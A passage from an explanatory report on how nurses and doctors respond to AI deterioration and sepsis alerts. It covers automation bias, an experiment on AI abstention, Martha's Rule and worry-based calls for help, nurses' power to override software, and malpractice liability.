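If nurses did start checking patients less because of a green icon, they would be making a mistake that psychologists have studied in flight simulators since the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because an automated aid didn't alert them. In a commission error, they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence that it is wrong. Giving antibiotics to a patient without an infection because an alert appeared would be a commission error.

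### Six events without a prompt

Skitka's team tested 80 students on a simulated flight. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events, but it missed six out of 100. The researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

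Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events rather than 84, because the aid helped with the events it announced. They also underestimated how often it announced events, guessing 81% on average when the true figure was 94%.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a similar pattern in a medical task. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with a list of medicines that included a dangerous one. Students missed the danger 49% of the time with no software checking, 8% when the software gave a correct warning and 78% when it failed to warn them. The students could look up any medicine in the same program, and the researchers had told them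 always to do so. Interruptions and longer cases made no measurable difference.

The 78% does not isolate the effect of a missing warning, because in those cases the software also gave a false warning about a safe medicine. The false warning may have distracted students from the real danger or convinced them that the software was working.

Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of how good such software has to be. If it catches a share s of the dangerous prescriptions, students miss 8% of those and 78% of the rest:

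share missed = 0.08 × s + 0.78 × (1 − s)

This is lower than 49% only if s is above about 41%. At a sensitivity of 60%, the setting used in the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model, students would miss 36% overall. At 33%, the sensitivity of Epic's first model at Michigan, they would miss 55%, which is more than they would miss without the software. Nobody knows whether ward staff respond to deterioration alerts as these students did to prescribing warnings. But the calculation shows how a system can help patients on average while making things worse for those it misses.

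### A higher bar for acting

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, propose three ways in which an aid can lead to omission errors. They draw partly on their own study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Someone using the software may search the rest of the image less carefully. They may treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer, although the designers did not intend this. Or they may start to require stronger signs before acting without a mark. A radiologist who would once have recalled a woman with a moderately suspicious shadow might wait for the software to mark it, and not recall her if it doesn't.

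These effects don't require the radiologist to trust the software. In the X-ray study, they could occur even among people who said they distrusted it. It is also reasonable to spend less time on unmarked images if most marks are false and most unmarked images are normal, although doing so will sometimes seriously harm a patient.

A nurse who is already worried has already looked for signs of deterioration. The bigger risk is that they will want more evidence before acting. On a ward without software, the nurse would have phoned a doctor at this point, but with software they may wait to see whether an alert appears.

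### Compliance and reliance

Researchers also distinguish between two kinds of trust in an alert system. Compliance means acting when there is an alert, and reliance means not acting when there isn't one. In theory, each depends on a different kind of error. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make later alerts less believable. Misses should reduce reliance, since people who can't trust the absence of an alert will check the data themselves. If the theory is right, alert fatigue should make staff slower to respond to alerts without changing how closely they watch patients who have no alert.

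Experiments only partly support this. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group's alarm gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials and no misses. Another group's alarm missed 32 of 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

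Students in the false-alarm group had no reason to look at the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even when no alarm had sounded, they tracked worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. Misses did not slow students' responses to alarms. False alarms therefore reduced both kinds of trust, while misses reduced only reliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested systems that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for a particular digit in blurred images, with a red cue if the system had detected it and a green cue if it hadn't. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups, but students relied on them when 95% of red cues were right and gave them no weight when only 75% were. Misses may matter more than this suggests, since Wiczorek and colleagues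 also cite an experiment in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance.

At the settings used in the four-site study, only 13% to 26% of alerts from Epic's second sepsis model were right. If the laboratory results carried over to wards, staff would ignore a missing alert altogether. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) offers a little support for this from practice. It examined a real reminder system for preventing heart disease and found evidence of compliance among physicians but not of reliance.

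However, wards differ from these experiments in ways that could encourage reliance on the AI. The students in both laboratories faced a real problem in half the trials and learned after each trial whether they had been right. On a ward, nearly all patients without an alert stay stable, so the absence of an alert almost always seems correct. When a patient does deteriorate without an alert, the nurse may have gone home before anyone finds out.

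### Withholding the wrong predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied a situation closer to the worried nurse's. They asked clinicians directly about every likely diagnosis, so nobody could fail to think of one. They tested what clinicians would do when the AI abstained, meaning that clinicians were told it was giving no prediction.

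Some developers see abstention as a safety feature, because a clinician can't be misled by a wrong prediction they never see. Most tests of the idea have been simulations, which assume that when an AI abstains, clinicians decide as they would without it. Jabbour and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

The experiment included 259 clinicians in nine American states. Most were senior hospital doctors, 66 were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and apparently none were ward nurses. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnosis. The correct treatments were antibiotics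 for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician assessed nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly assigned clinicians saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers replaced 28 of the 135 predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Three of each clinician's six AI cases included at least one of these 28 predictions.

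The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which AI predictions to withhold, which no real system could do. About 25 of the 28 withheld predictions were wrong. The researchers included a few correct ones because a real system would sometimes abstain unnecessarily. Choosing the predictions this way let them study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how accurately a system abstains.

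Clinicians in the second group also had to pass a comprehension check to continue. The correct answer was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

### What happened to the missed treatments

The main results cover only the 28 conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
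|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions clearly did harm. Withholding those predictions returned needless treatments to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the AI abstained. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

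In the middle column, if a patient had pneumonia and the AI was wrong about it, the clinician saw a low score for pneumonia. Most of the missed treatments in that column therefore happened when clinicians saw a falsely low score, which is roughly the position of a nurse whose patient is deteriorating without an alert from an ordinary warning system. Clinicians missed 41% of treatments when they saw a low score and 42% when they saw a message that the AI was giving no opinion, so they seem to have treated the message much like a low score.

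In the first section's example, 120 of 1,000 worrying patients deteriorate without an alert. If the rate at which clinicians fail to act rose from 31% to 42%, as in this experiment, they would fail to act on about 50 of those patients instead of 37. This is only an illustration, because the experiment did not involve deteriorating ward patients.

### Doubts about the result

The increase in missed treatments is less certain than it looks in the table. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, but they put the treatment results in the main text because treatment is what affects patients. The diagnostic results, which are in an appendix, show a smaller effect. Clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the wrong prediction and 62% when the AI withheld it, so abstention restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Missed diagnoses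 rose from 39% to 46%, but the paper does not mark this increase as statistically significant.

The AI's abstention also seemed to affect diagnosis and treatment differently. When the AI abstained, missed diagnoses rose and needless ones fell from 28% to 21%, as would happen if clinicians simply became more reluctant to diagnose a condition. Missed treatments also rose, but needless treatments stayed the same, so treatment decisions got worse overall. All of these estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between diagnosis and treatment may be partly chance.

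Another weakness is that every clinician did the three cases without AI first. Missed treatments then rose by almost the same amount in both AI groups, and tiredness or haste towards the end of a 20-minute survey could have contributed to both increases. Clinicians did improve on the conditions where the AI was right, from 76% to 83% in the group with abstentions, but the correct predictions could have hidden any effect of tiredness. A third group doing all nine cases without AI would have shown whether missed treatments rose anyway.

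The researchers also found a mistake in how the survey selected the first three cases. Each clinician was supposed to see a patient only once, but some saw the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. Someone who remembered their first answer might repeat it, making the AI seem less influential than it was. When Jabbour and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second viewings, the results did not change, so they kept all the responses.

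### Clinicians who had used AI before

Missed treatments rose mostly among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. When the AI abstained, their rate rose from 30% to 43%, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had used one.

The evidence that experience protects clinicians is tentative, because this was an exploratory analysis without significance tests and only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the group with abstentions. The experienced clinicians also missed more treatments to begin with, so the two groups ended up only six points apart. They were older on average and more likely to be doctors, and either difference could have affected the result. Longer medical training alone did not seem to help, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

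### Why "no opinion" might sound like "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the comprehension check. In a real system, the message could instead be a sign of higher risk, because a model that abstains when it is unsure will often do so for patients near its alert threshold, whose risk is usually well above average.

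The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Suppose a patient has heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure but no prediction for pneumonia. A doctor may concentrate on the heart failure and prescribe a diuretic but no antibiotic. Jabbour and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which abstention reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions. In that task, people saw either all the AI's predictions or none, so no prediction could draw attention away from another.

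The risk on a ward depends on which explanation is right. If clinicians read "no opinion" as "no", any missing prediction could mislead them. If the cause is availability, a hospital with a single deterioration score is at less risk, because the problem arises when several systems run side by side. An alert about a patient's kidneys, for example, could make a doctor less likely to think of sepsis when the sepsis model gives no alert.

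### From a survey to a ward

In ordinary practice, a missing alert comes with no message and no comprehension check. A nurse often can't tell whether the model has given a low score or has no usable score, as with Epic's second sepsis model in the first hour before a blood count. Since clinicians in the experiment missed more treatments even after reading an explanation of what the message meant, staff without an explanation could plausibly do worse. But ward staff see far more false alarms than these clinicians did, so they may have learned to rely on the software less.

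A survey also leaves out most of what a worried clinician can do. The clinicians spent about two minutes on each case and had to make a final decision. On a ward they could repeat the vital signs, order a test or come back in half an hour, which might correct an early mistake. They might also take more care with a real patient. Jabbour and colleagues accept that their results need testing in real hospitals.

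No published study seems to have measured directly whether staff watch patients less closely when a deterioration or sepsis system has not flagged them. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026), an interview study with staff and patients about a wearable monitor. Nurses valued following trends away from the bedside and deciding from the nurses' station who needed them first. This could lead them to visit patients with good readings less often, but interviews can't show whether it did.

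*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that earlier reviews and randomised trials had found no clear benefit from NEWS or similar scores. It quotes a 2019 review warning that such scores might even harm care because they may not work as well as people expect. Staff could, for example, pay less attention to low-scoring patients, but a lack of benefit is not evidence that they do. Scores could also fail to help because they only show what staff already know.

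Even if nobody trusts the software, alerts could take up time that staff would have spent on other patients, as with the rapid response teams discussed earlier. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates a physician assistant who covers about 200 patients in a shift and can check only a limited number of them. Patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model compete for those checks with patients whom staff have noticed themselves, and the assistant sees them first come, first served. The researchers assumed this competition and did not observe it on a ward.

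### Training, prompts and second opinions

Warning staff about automation bias has a poor record of preventing omission errors. Skitka's second experiment used the same flight task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they had to. They told a third group about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

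Only the training about errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6. Nothing reduced omission errors, including the presence of a second person. The "Verify" prompt appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not help when the aid missed an event.

Some common recommendations for hospitals have the same gap. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* recommends that clinicians give a reason when they override the software, that hospitals audit its use, and that a second person check high-risk decisions. When there is no alert, a clinician has no recommendation to override and may not realise there is a decision to check. An audit could help if it included patients who deteriorated without an alert, but an audit that starts from the list of alerts would miss them.

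People may check automation more carefully when they feel responsible for how they use it than when someone else holds them accountable. In a study of airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, and a threat of legal blame may not make anyone more careful. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they expected, so hospitals should compare what staff recall about an alert with the computer's log.

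Knowing how often a system misses seems more promising. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew that their alarm was prone to misses, and they accepted its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed. However, this vigilance made their tracking worse, and they had feedback after every trial. A hospital could give nurses something similar by telling them each month how many patients deteriorated without an alert and what the first signs were. No one appears to have tested this with a deterioration warning system.

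Replacing an empty space on the display with "no score: blood count missing" would give a nurse true and useful information, but Jabbour and colleagues' message was also true, and clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without AI. The wording might need to include an instruction, such as to assess the patient as usual and send blood for testing, and a hospital would also have to test whether that changed what staff did.

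Another approach is to have clinicians make their own judgement before they see the software's output. In the breast-screening programme that Alberdi and colleagues studied, radiologists could add a recall after seeing the software's marks, but were not supposed to cancel one they had already decided on. A ward could copy this by asking nurses to record whether they want a doctor to come before they open the score, and by not letting a low score withdraw the request. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this takes time and may not stop people from requiring stronger signs before they act. A nurse who expects the software to catch anything serious may decide, even before looking at the score, not to ask for a doctor.

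## Martha's Rule and other rules that let worry alone summon help

Long before hospitals had AI warning software, some let staff call for help even if a patient's score was low. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* lists a 1995 analysis of calls that worried staff had made to a medical emergency team, the Australian form of the rapid response team.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where any member of the clinical staff, including physiotherapists and social workers, could phone 7777 to summon an intensive care doctor and nurse. A large red poster on every ward listed the criteria for calling, any one of which was enough. The first was "staff member is worried about the patient", ahead of a heart rate below 40 or above 130.

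The poster instructed staff to call, so a nurse worried about a patient whose charted readings were normal did not have to justify phoning. *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* explains that the worry category exists so that staff can get senior help with any possible emergency.

Other hospitals add worry to a points total, which is much weaker. NEWS2 gives no points for worry. If it gave one, the feverish patient in the first section would go from 4 to 5 and get an urgent review, but a patient with perfect readings would only go from 0 to 1 and wouldn't get one. The review of nurses' worry found that six of seven Australian teams accepted worry as a reason to call, while three British teams used points totals that left it out.

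British guidance has since moved closer to the Australian rule. The Royal College of Physicians, for example, instructs that concern overrides a NEWS2 total. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, also uses NEWS2 to grade the risk from sepsis in adults, but tells clinicians to use their judgement as well. They can grade the risk higher than the NEWS2 total alone would put it if, for example, the skin is mottled or ashen, which NEWS2 does not measure. A poster with a phone number goes further, because it also specifies who must respond.

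### What happened to the patients

The share of calls prompted by worry varies widely between hospitals. Santiano, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Medical Emergency Team calls comparing subjective to "objective" call criteria*, studied 3,194 calls at six hospitals over a year. Worry was the most common single reason, at 29%. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, studied 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo. Nurses' worry was the only reason for 27% of calls and one of the reasons for another 39%.

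The share attributed to "serious concern" was only 3.8% among the 7,936 patients in *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service*, and 6.8% in *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls in a Tertiary Emergency Department*, which covered admitted patients still in the emergency department. Both studies use that label, which may discourage a merely uneasy nurse from calling.

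The share of calls attributed to worry also depends on which other criteria a hospital lists. More than a quarter of the calls made out of worry that Santiano and colleagues studied were about low oxygen saturation, and another 14% were about respiratory distress. A hospital that lists low oxygen as a separate reason would count many of the same calls under vital signs. Nurses who call out of worry are therefore often responding to something they have measured, so the 29% overstates how often they called on a hunch.

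Patients did better after calls for worry than after calls for abnormal vital signs. In the six hospitals, 1.1% of calls for worry ended in a cardiac arrest, compared with 7.6% of the others, and patients were more likely to stay on the ward after a call for worry. In São Paulo, 40% of patients went to intensive care after a call for worry alone, compared with 50% after a call for vital signs alone.

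Gentil and colleagues suggest that nurses' worry brings the team early enough to avoid some transfers. But nurses may also worry about patients who are less ill, which would produce the same figures. They report that, after adjustment, transfer was 57% less likely when worry was the only reason for the call, a much larger difference than in the raw figures. However, they adjusted for the drugs, tests and procedures that followed the call. These may be part of how the team helped, or a sign of how ill the patient was, so the adjusted figure is hard to interpret.

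Even if these patients were less ill on average, many of them were seriously ill. Six hours before the call, only 4.4% of the worry-only group had a MEWS total above 5. The share was just as low among patients whose vital signs later triggered a call, so the score gave little warning in either group.

*Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* followed 3,841 patients whom a team had moved to intensive or step-down care. About 17% of those whose call mentioned worry died in hospital, close to the 17.6% for the whole group. Among patients with low oxygen, 25% died.

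None of these studies can show that adding worry to the list of criteria saves lives, because none compares hospitals with and without that criterion. The effect on patients was also unclear in the 2015 review of nurses' worry.

### Martha's Rule

A worried nurse can call a medical emergency team even when the patient's chart looks reassuring. Martha's Rule, a newer English scheme, is for cases where colleagues have heard a concern but not acted on it.

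Martha Mills was 13 when she died in 2021. She had injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis in hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule* now requires hospital staff to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and to act on the answers in a structured way. Any staff who think a patient is deteriorating, but are not getting a response, can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can do the same, and hospitals must advertise this.

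A worried relative speaks to the ward team first. If that doesn't settle the concern, they phone the hospital's dedicated number and ask for a rapid review. A rapid review differs from a second opinion, in which another professional reconsiders a diagnosis or treatment plan. It also differs from the Australian criterion, because a nurse is supposed to have raised the concern already.

The scheme began at 143 sites in May 2024. The standard NHS contract requires every trust to have all three parts in place by 31 March 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced an extension to maternity care in June 2026. Emergency departments have until March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

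From September 2024 to May 2026, hospitals received 16,160 calls, of which 4,986 (31%) were about acute deterioration. The deterioration calls led to 664 transfers of care and 2,301 other changes in treatment, such as antibiotics, scans or surgery. In the remaining 2,021 cases, the reviewing team only gave advice.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists 574 transfers. About 200 were to intensive care or high-dependency units, and 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to specialist wards. NHS England (2026) described the transfers in an earlier set of figures more strongly, as potentially life-saving moves to enhanced levels of care. Roughly one deterioration call in 22 had a move to intensive or high-dependency care as its main outcome. Some of those patients would probably have gone there later anyway, perhaps too late, and without a comparison group nobody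 can tell how many of them the calls saved.

### Calls when the score was low

In the year to May 2026, 82% of the deterioration calls concerned patients whose early warning score would not have triggered escalation. This is not the share of all deteriorating patients that the scores miss, because when a score is high, a team usually comes without anyone phoning the Martha's Rule number, so most of those patients never enter the figures.

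As the first section explained, the likelihood ratio for the absence of an alert should come from patients somebody is already worried about. The data do help with this. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls.

| Outcome of the call | Score would have triggered escalation | Score would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 90 | 254 |
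| Other change in treatment | 270 | 994 |
| Advice only | 79 | 568 |
| Total | 439 | 1,816 |

A low score preceded 78% of the 1,608 calls that led to a transfer or a change in treatment, and 88% of the calls that led only to advice. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.88. A call had a 71% chance of leading to either change before the score was known, and a low score reduced that chance only to 69%.

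The figures probably make the score look less useful than it is, because they leave out its successes, the patients whose high score brought help in the ordinary way. They also include only calls that staff later classed as acute deterioration, and a low score may have influenced that decision. "Change in treatment" is a broad category that includes blood tests. NHS England warns against using the figures for statistical comparisons between ways of raising concerns. Still, when a relative or nurse was worried enough to phone a second team, that team usually found something to do, whether or not the score was low.

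### The cost of answering

More than two-thirds of Martha's Rule calls have been about something other than deterioration, and the proportion is growing. In NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025), 41% of calls so far had concerned deterioration. By May 2026 the cumulative share had fallen to 31%. Subtracting the earlier totals gives a share of about 24% for calls in April and May 2026.

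In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse says their hospital had run a similar service for six years and typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient. As more people heard of Martha's Rule, more of them phoned about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants to keep the scheme, but with clearer expectations, other routes for other problems and support for staff who take difficult calls.

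Although the share of calls that are about deterioration has fallen, their number has risen from roughly 200 a month in the first 11 months to about 325 a month in spring 2026. A falling share comes with reaching more people, and it would be a mistake to discourage callers just to raise it. There are three other calls for each one about deterioration, which is no worse than the three to seven false alerts for each true one from Epic's second sepsis model.

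Many of the other calls are useful. By May 2026, 4,208 had led staff to deal with clinical concerns such as delayed tests or medicines, and another 4,107 had helped resolve problems with communication or discharge. A family that phones because nobody has explained a delayed scan has a real problem, even if it is expensive to have a critical care nurse solve it.

The total workload is still small. In March 2026, 216 sites reported 1,180 calls, or between five and six each on average. In the study of admitted patients in an emergency department, emergency team visits lasted 41 minutes on average. If Martha's Rule reviews took as long, they would take up under four hours a month at an average site, multiplied by the number of staff who attend. The total would be higher at a busy hospital, and even a single call can take a nurse away from a sicker patient. The National Institute for Health and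 Care Research is funding a national evaluation that will cover staffing and resources as well as patients' outcomes.

### Who makes the call

Deterioration calls disproportionately involved patients from deprived areas, which suggests that a right to phone a hospital and disagree with its staff does not mostly benefit confident, well-connected families, as it might have. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of these calls but 21.3% of hospital care, measured in periods under one consultant. For the least deprived fifth, the figures were 14.5% and 18.2%. Part of the difference may come from where the first sites were, since NHS England compared their patients with those of the whole country.

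Less encouragingly, White patients were slightly over-represented, and patients in the "other ethnic groups" category accounted for 2.0% of calls but 2.9% of care. Children under 16 accounted for 6.7% of calls but 9.2% of care, which is disappointing because the scheme was created after the death of a 13-year-old. About 4% of deterioration calls concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but there is no comparable figure for all inpatients.

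These comparisons also can't show how many patients got worse without anyone phoning for help. A patient who is confused, alone or unable to speak English may have no one to phone for them.

The daily question addresses this problem best because staff have to ask everyone. Staff had asked it in 78% of the deterioration cases recorded between June 2025 and March 2026. When they had, it prompted the call 24% of the time, and 80% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. A hospital that advertises its phone number but neglects the question will mainly help patients who already have someone to speak for them.

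Staff use the scheme much less than families do.

| Caller, to March 2026 | Calls | About deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff made 1,781 of the 12,301 Martha's Rule calls in the first 18 months, according to GB News' *NHS hails 'Martha's Rule' as life-saving*, whose headline wrongly says 12,000 staff raised concerns. In March 2026 staff made 156 calls, fewer than one per reporting site. They may rarely need the phone number because they can call a rapid response team directly. They may also be reluctant to go over a colleague's head, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

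### Worried staff who don't call

Staff can be reluctant to call for help even where the rules are clear. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how staff recognise deterioration and call for help, describes a study by Shearer and colleagues at four Australian hospitals. They interviewed 91 staff involved in cases where a patient met the calling criteria but nobody called the rapid response team. About 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria, and 76% had been quite or very concerned. The most common reason for not calling, given by about half, was that they felt the ward had the situation under control. Shearer and colleagues concluded that the causes were mainly social and cultural.

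Doctors hesitate too. The same review describes a Brazilian hospital where the call to the team came at least half an hour late for 29% of patients when a doctor made it, compared with 18% when a nurse did.

Nurses have more trouble justifying a call when worry is their only reason than when the patient has abnormal vital signs, as these patients did. In *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, nurses on a general medical unit were sometimes unsure whether to call when the problem was less obvious, or whether others would think their reason appropriate. Hospitals could ease these doubts by telling nurses how many patients went to intensive care after calls made out of worry.

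### Adam Hart and the sepsis alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which an AI system did raise an alert. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

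Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. The woman's kidneys could not remove a large volume of fluid, and Hart warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The article doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been correct, in which case the danger came from a protocol that required the same order for every flagged patient. The story is mainly Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of staff.

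Hart's objection was specific, and anyone could have checked it by looking at the patient, but it did not change the charge nurse's mind. The disagreement ended only because a doctor happened to overhear it. Under a rule like the Australian one, Hart could have phoned for a senior review.

A nurse whose patient has no alert may be in a weaker position than Hart, who could prevent the treatment, at least for a while, by declining to give it. A nurse who wants a doctor to come has to persuade somebody else to act, and a busy colleague can cite the low score as a reason to say no. The nurse may also have no evidence as visible as a catheter.

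Hospital policies on responding to alerts can take up time that nurses need to follow up their own concerns. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff still had to assess each patient in person, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. Mitchell's figure is an estimate, and most systems produce a much higher proportion of false alarms. The policy requires staff to respond to alerts, but it may not require anyone to respond when a nurse is worried about a patient.

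### Power to override

In a 2024 union survey of American nurses, summarised by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of those whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes and risks said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The union has an interest in such a result, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

Nurses can't add points to a patient's NEWS2 score to reflect their own unease, but this is less serious than being unable to act when they disagree with the score. The restriction makes sense because the total should mean the same thing to everyone who reads it. If nurses could raise it at will, a doctor would not know whether a high score came from the patient's blood pressure or the nurse's opinion. A separate box for concern, with its own route to a review, would record the nurse's opinion without changing the score.

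Wells and Park (2026) make a broader criticism in *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is openly critical of how companies and hospitals introduce AI. They based a fictional nurse, Susan, on the experiences of nurses in their focus groups. Susan spends a week looking for someone on the staff who can override the AI system that sets her shifts, and finds no one. They also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors.

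For that last claim they cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article, so the claim adds little independent evidence. Their three detailed case studies cover software for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, and they left simple scores such as MEWS out of their inventory. Susan's problem is still relevant to deterioration, because if nobody on a ward can correct the number of nurses on a shift, each nurse has less time to notice that a patient looks worse.

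The American Nurses Association concluded in 2026 that AI must support nursing judgement, not replace it (HIT Consultant). National Nurses United, a union that has held more than 20 demonstrations about AI, wants protection for nurses who override it (OR Manager, 2025).

The wording of such protection matters for a nurse whose patient has no alert. A clause about overriding an AI's output would have covered Hart, who refused to follow one, but it might not cover a nurse who calls a team about a patient the software never flagged, because there was no output to override. The Australian poster covers both nurses, since its only condition is that a member of staff is worried.

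## Who is responsible when clinician and system disagree

Protection from an employer does not settle who is liable if a patient dies. The family would usually bring a negligence claim, but they may find it hard to decide whom to sue. Mello illustrates this difficulty with an invented case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital buys a sepsis tool called VitalSign, which scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Nurses had previously screened patients at the start of every shift, by observation and with a simpler, less accurate calculator.

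Mr. Park is recovering from surgery. His other illnesses and the operation make several of his vital signs unusual even when he is stable, and VitalSign gives no alert. By the time his nurse, Ms. Dee, notices that he is getting worse and calls a physician, he is severely septic. He dies despite appropriate treatment.

VitalSign may well be better than the calculator. Ms. Dee called as soon as she noticed a change. Mello, a law professor at Stanford, asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the tool only as a supplement to their old screening, and what it had told them about the tool's performance.

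### What a claim has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, the defendant's care fell below the required standard, the patient was injured, and the substandard care caused the injury. The duty is rarely in doubt for a clinician looking after a patient, so most arguments are about whether the care met the standard and whether it caused the injury.

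American courts have traditionally set the standard of care by custom, meaning what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would do. Mello contrasts this with a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, under which the standard is what similar providers regard as competent, even if common practice falls short of it. If most nurses using warning software had stopped making extra checks on patients without alerts, the older test might protect a nurse who did the same, but the newer one might not.

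To prove that poor care caused the harm, the family normally has to show that better care would probably have prevented it. Average results are rarely enough to prove this. Even if the New Jersey programme caused the whole fall in deaths there, it saved only about one in five of the high-risk patients who would otherwise have died, so any particular patient who died without it would probably have died with it too. A family needs evidence about their own relative, such as the coroner's finding that Martha Mills would probably have survived with earlier intensive care. Some American states also allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, even when the chance was below half.

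A family suing the software's maker has to show that a better system would have produced an alert, that someone would have acted on it in time, and that treatment would have worked. If a nurse was already worried, a claim against that nurse doesn't need the first step. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step has a 75% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The three steps needed against the maker then have a 42% chance of all being true, which is below half, while the two needed against the nurse have a 56% chance. Juries don't usually multiply probabilities, but the example shows how a family could prove its case against the nurse and not against the maker for the same death.

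### Alert or silence, worry or none

The table applies these principles to each combination of alert and clinician worry. The third column gives what the patient's side would have to show about the standard of care before turning to the cause of the harm.

| System | Clinician | What the patient's side must show | Effect of the system's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Worried | The response was too slow or inadequate | Helps the patient, since two warnings agreed |
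| Alert | Not worried | Dismissing the alert was unreasonable | Helps the patient, but less if most alerts are false |
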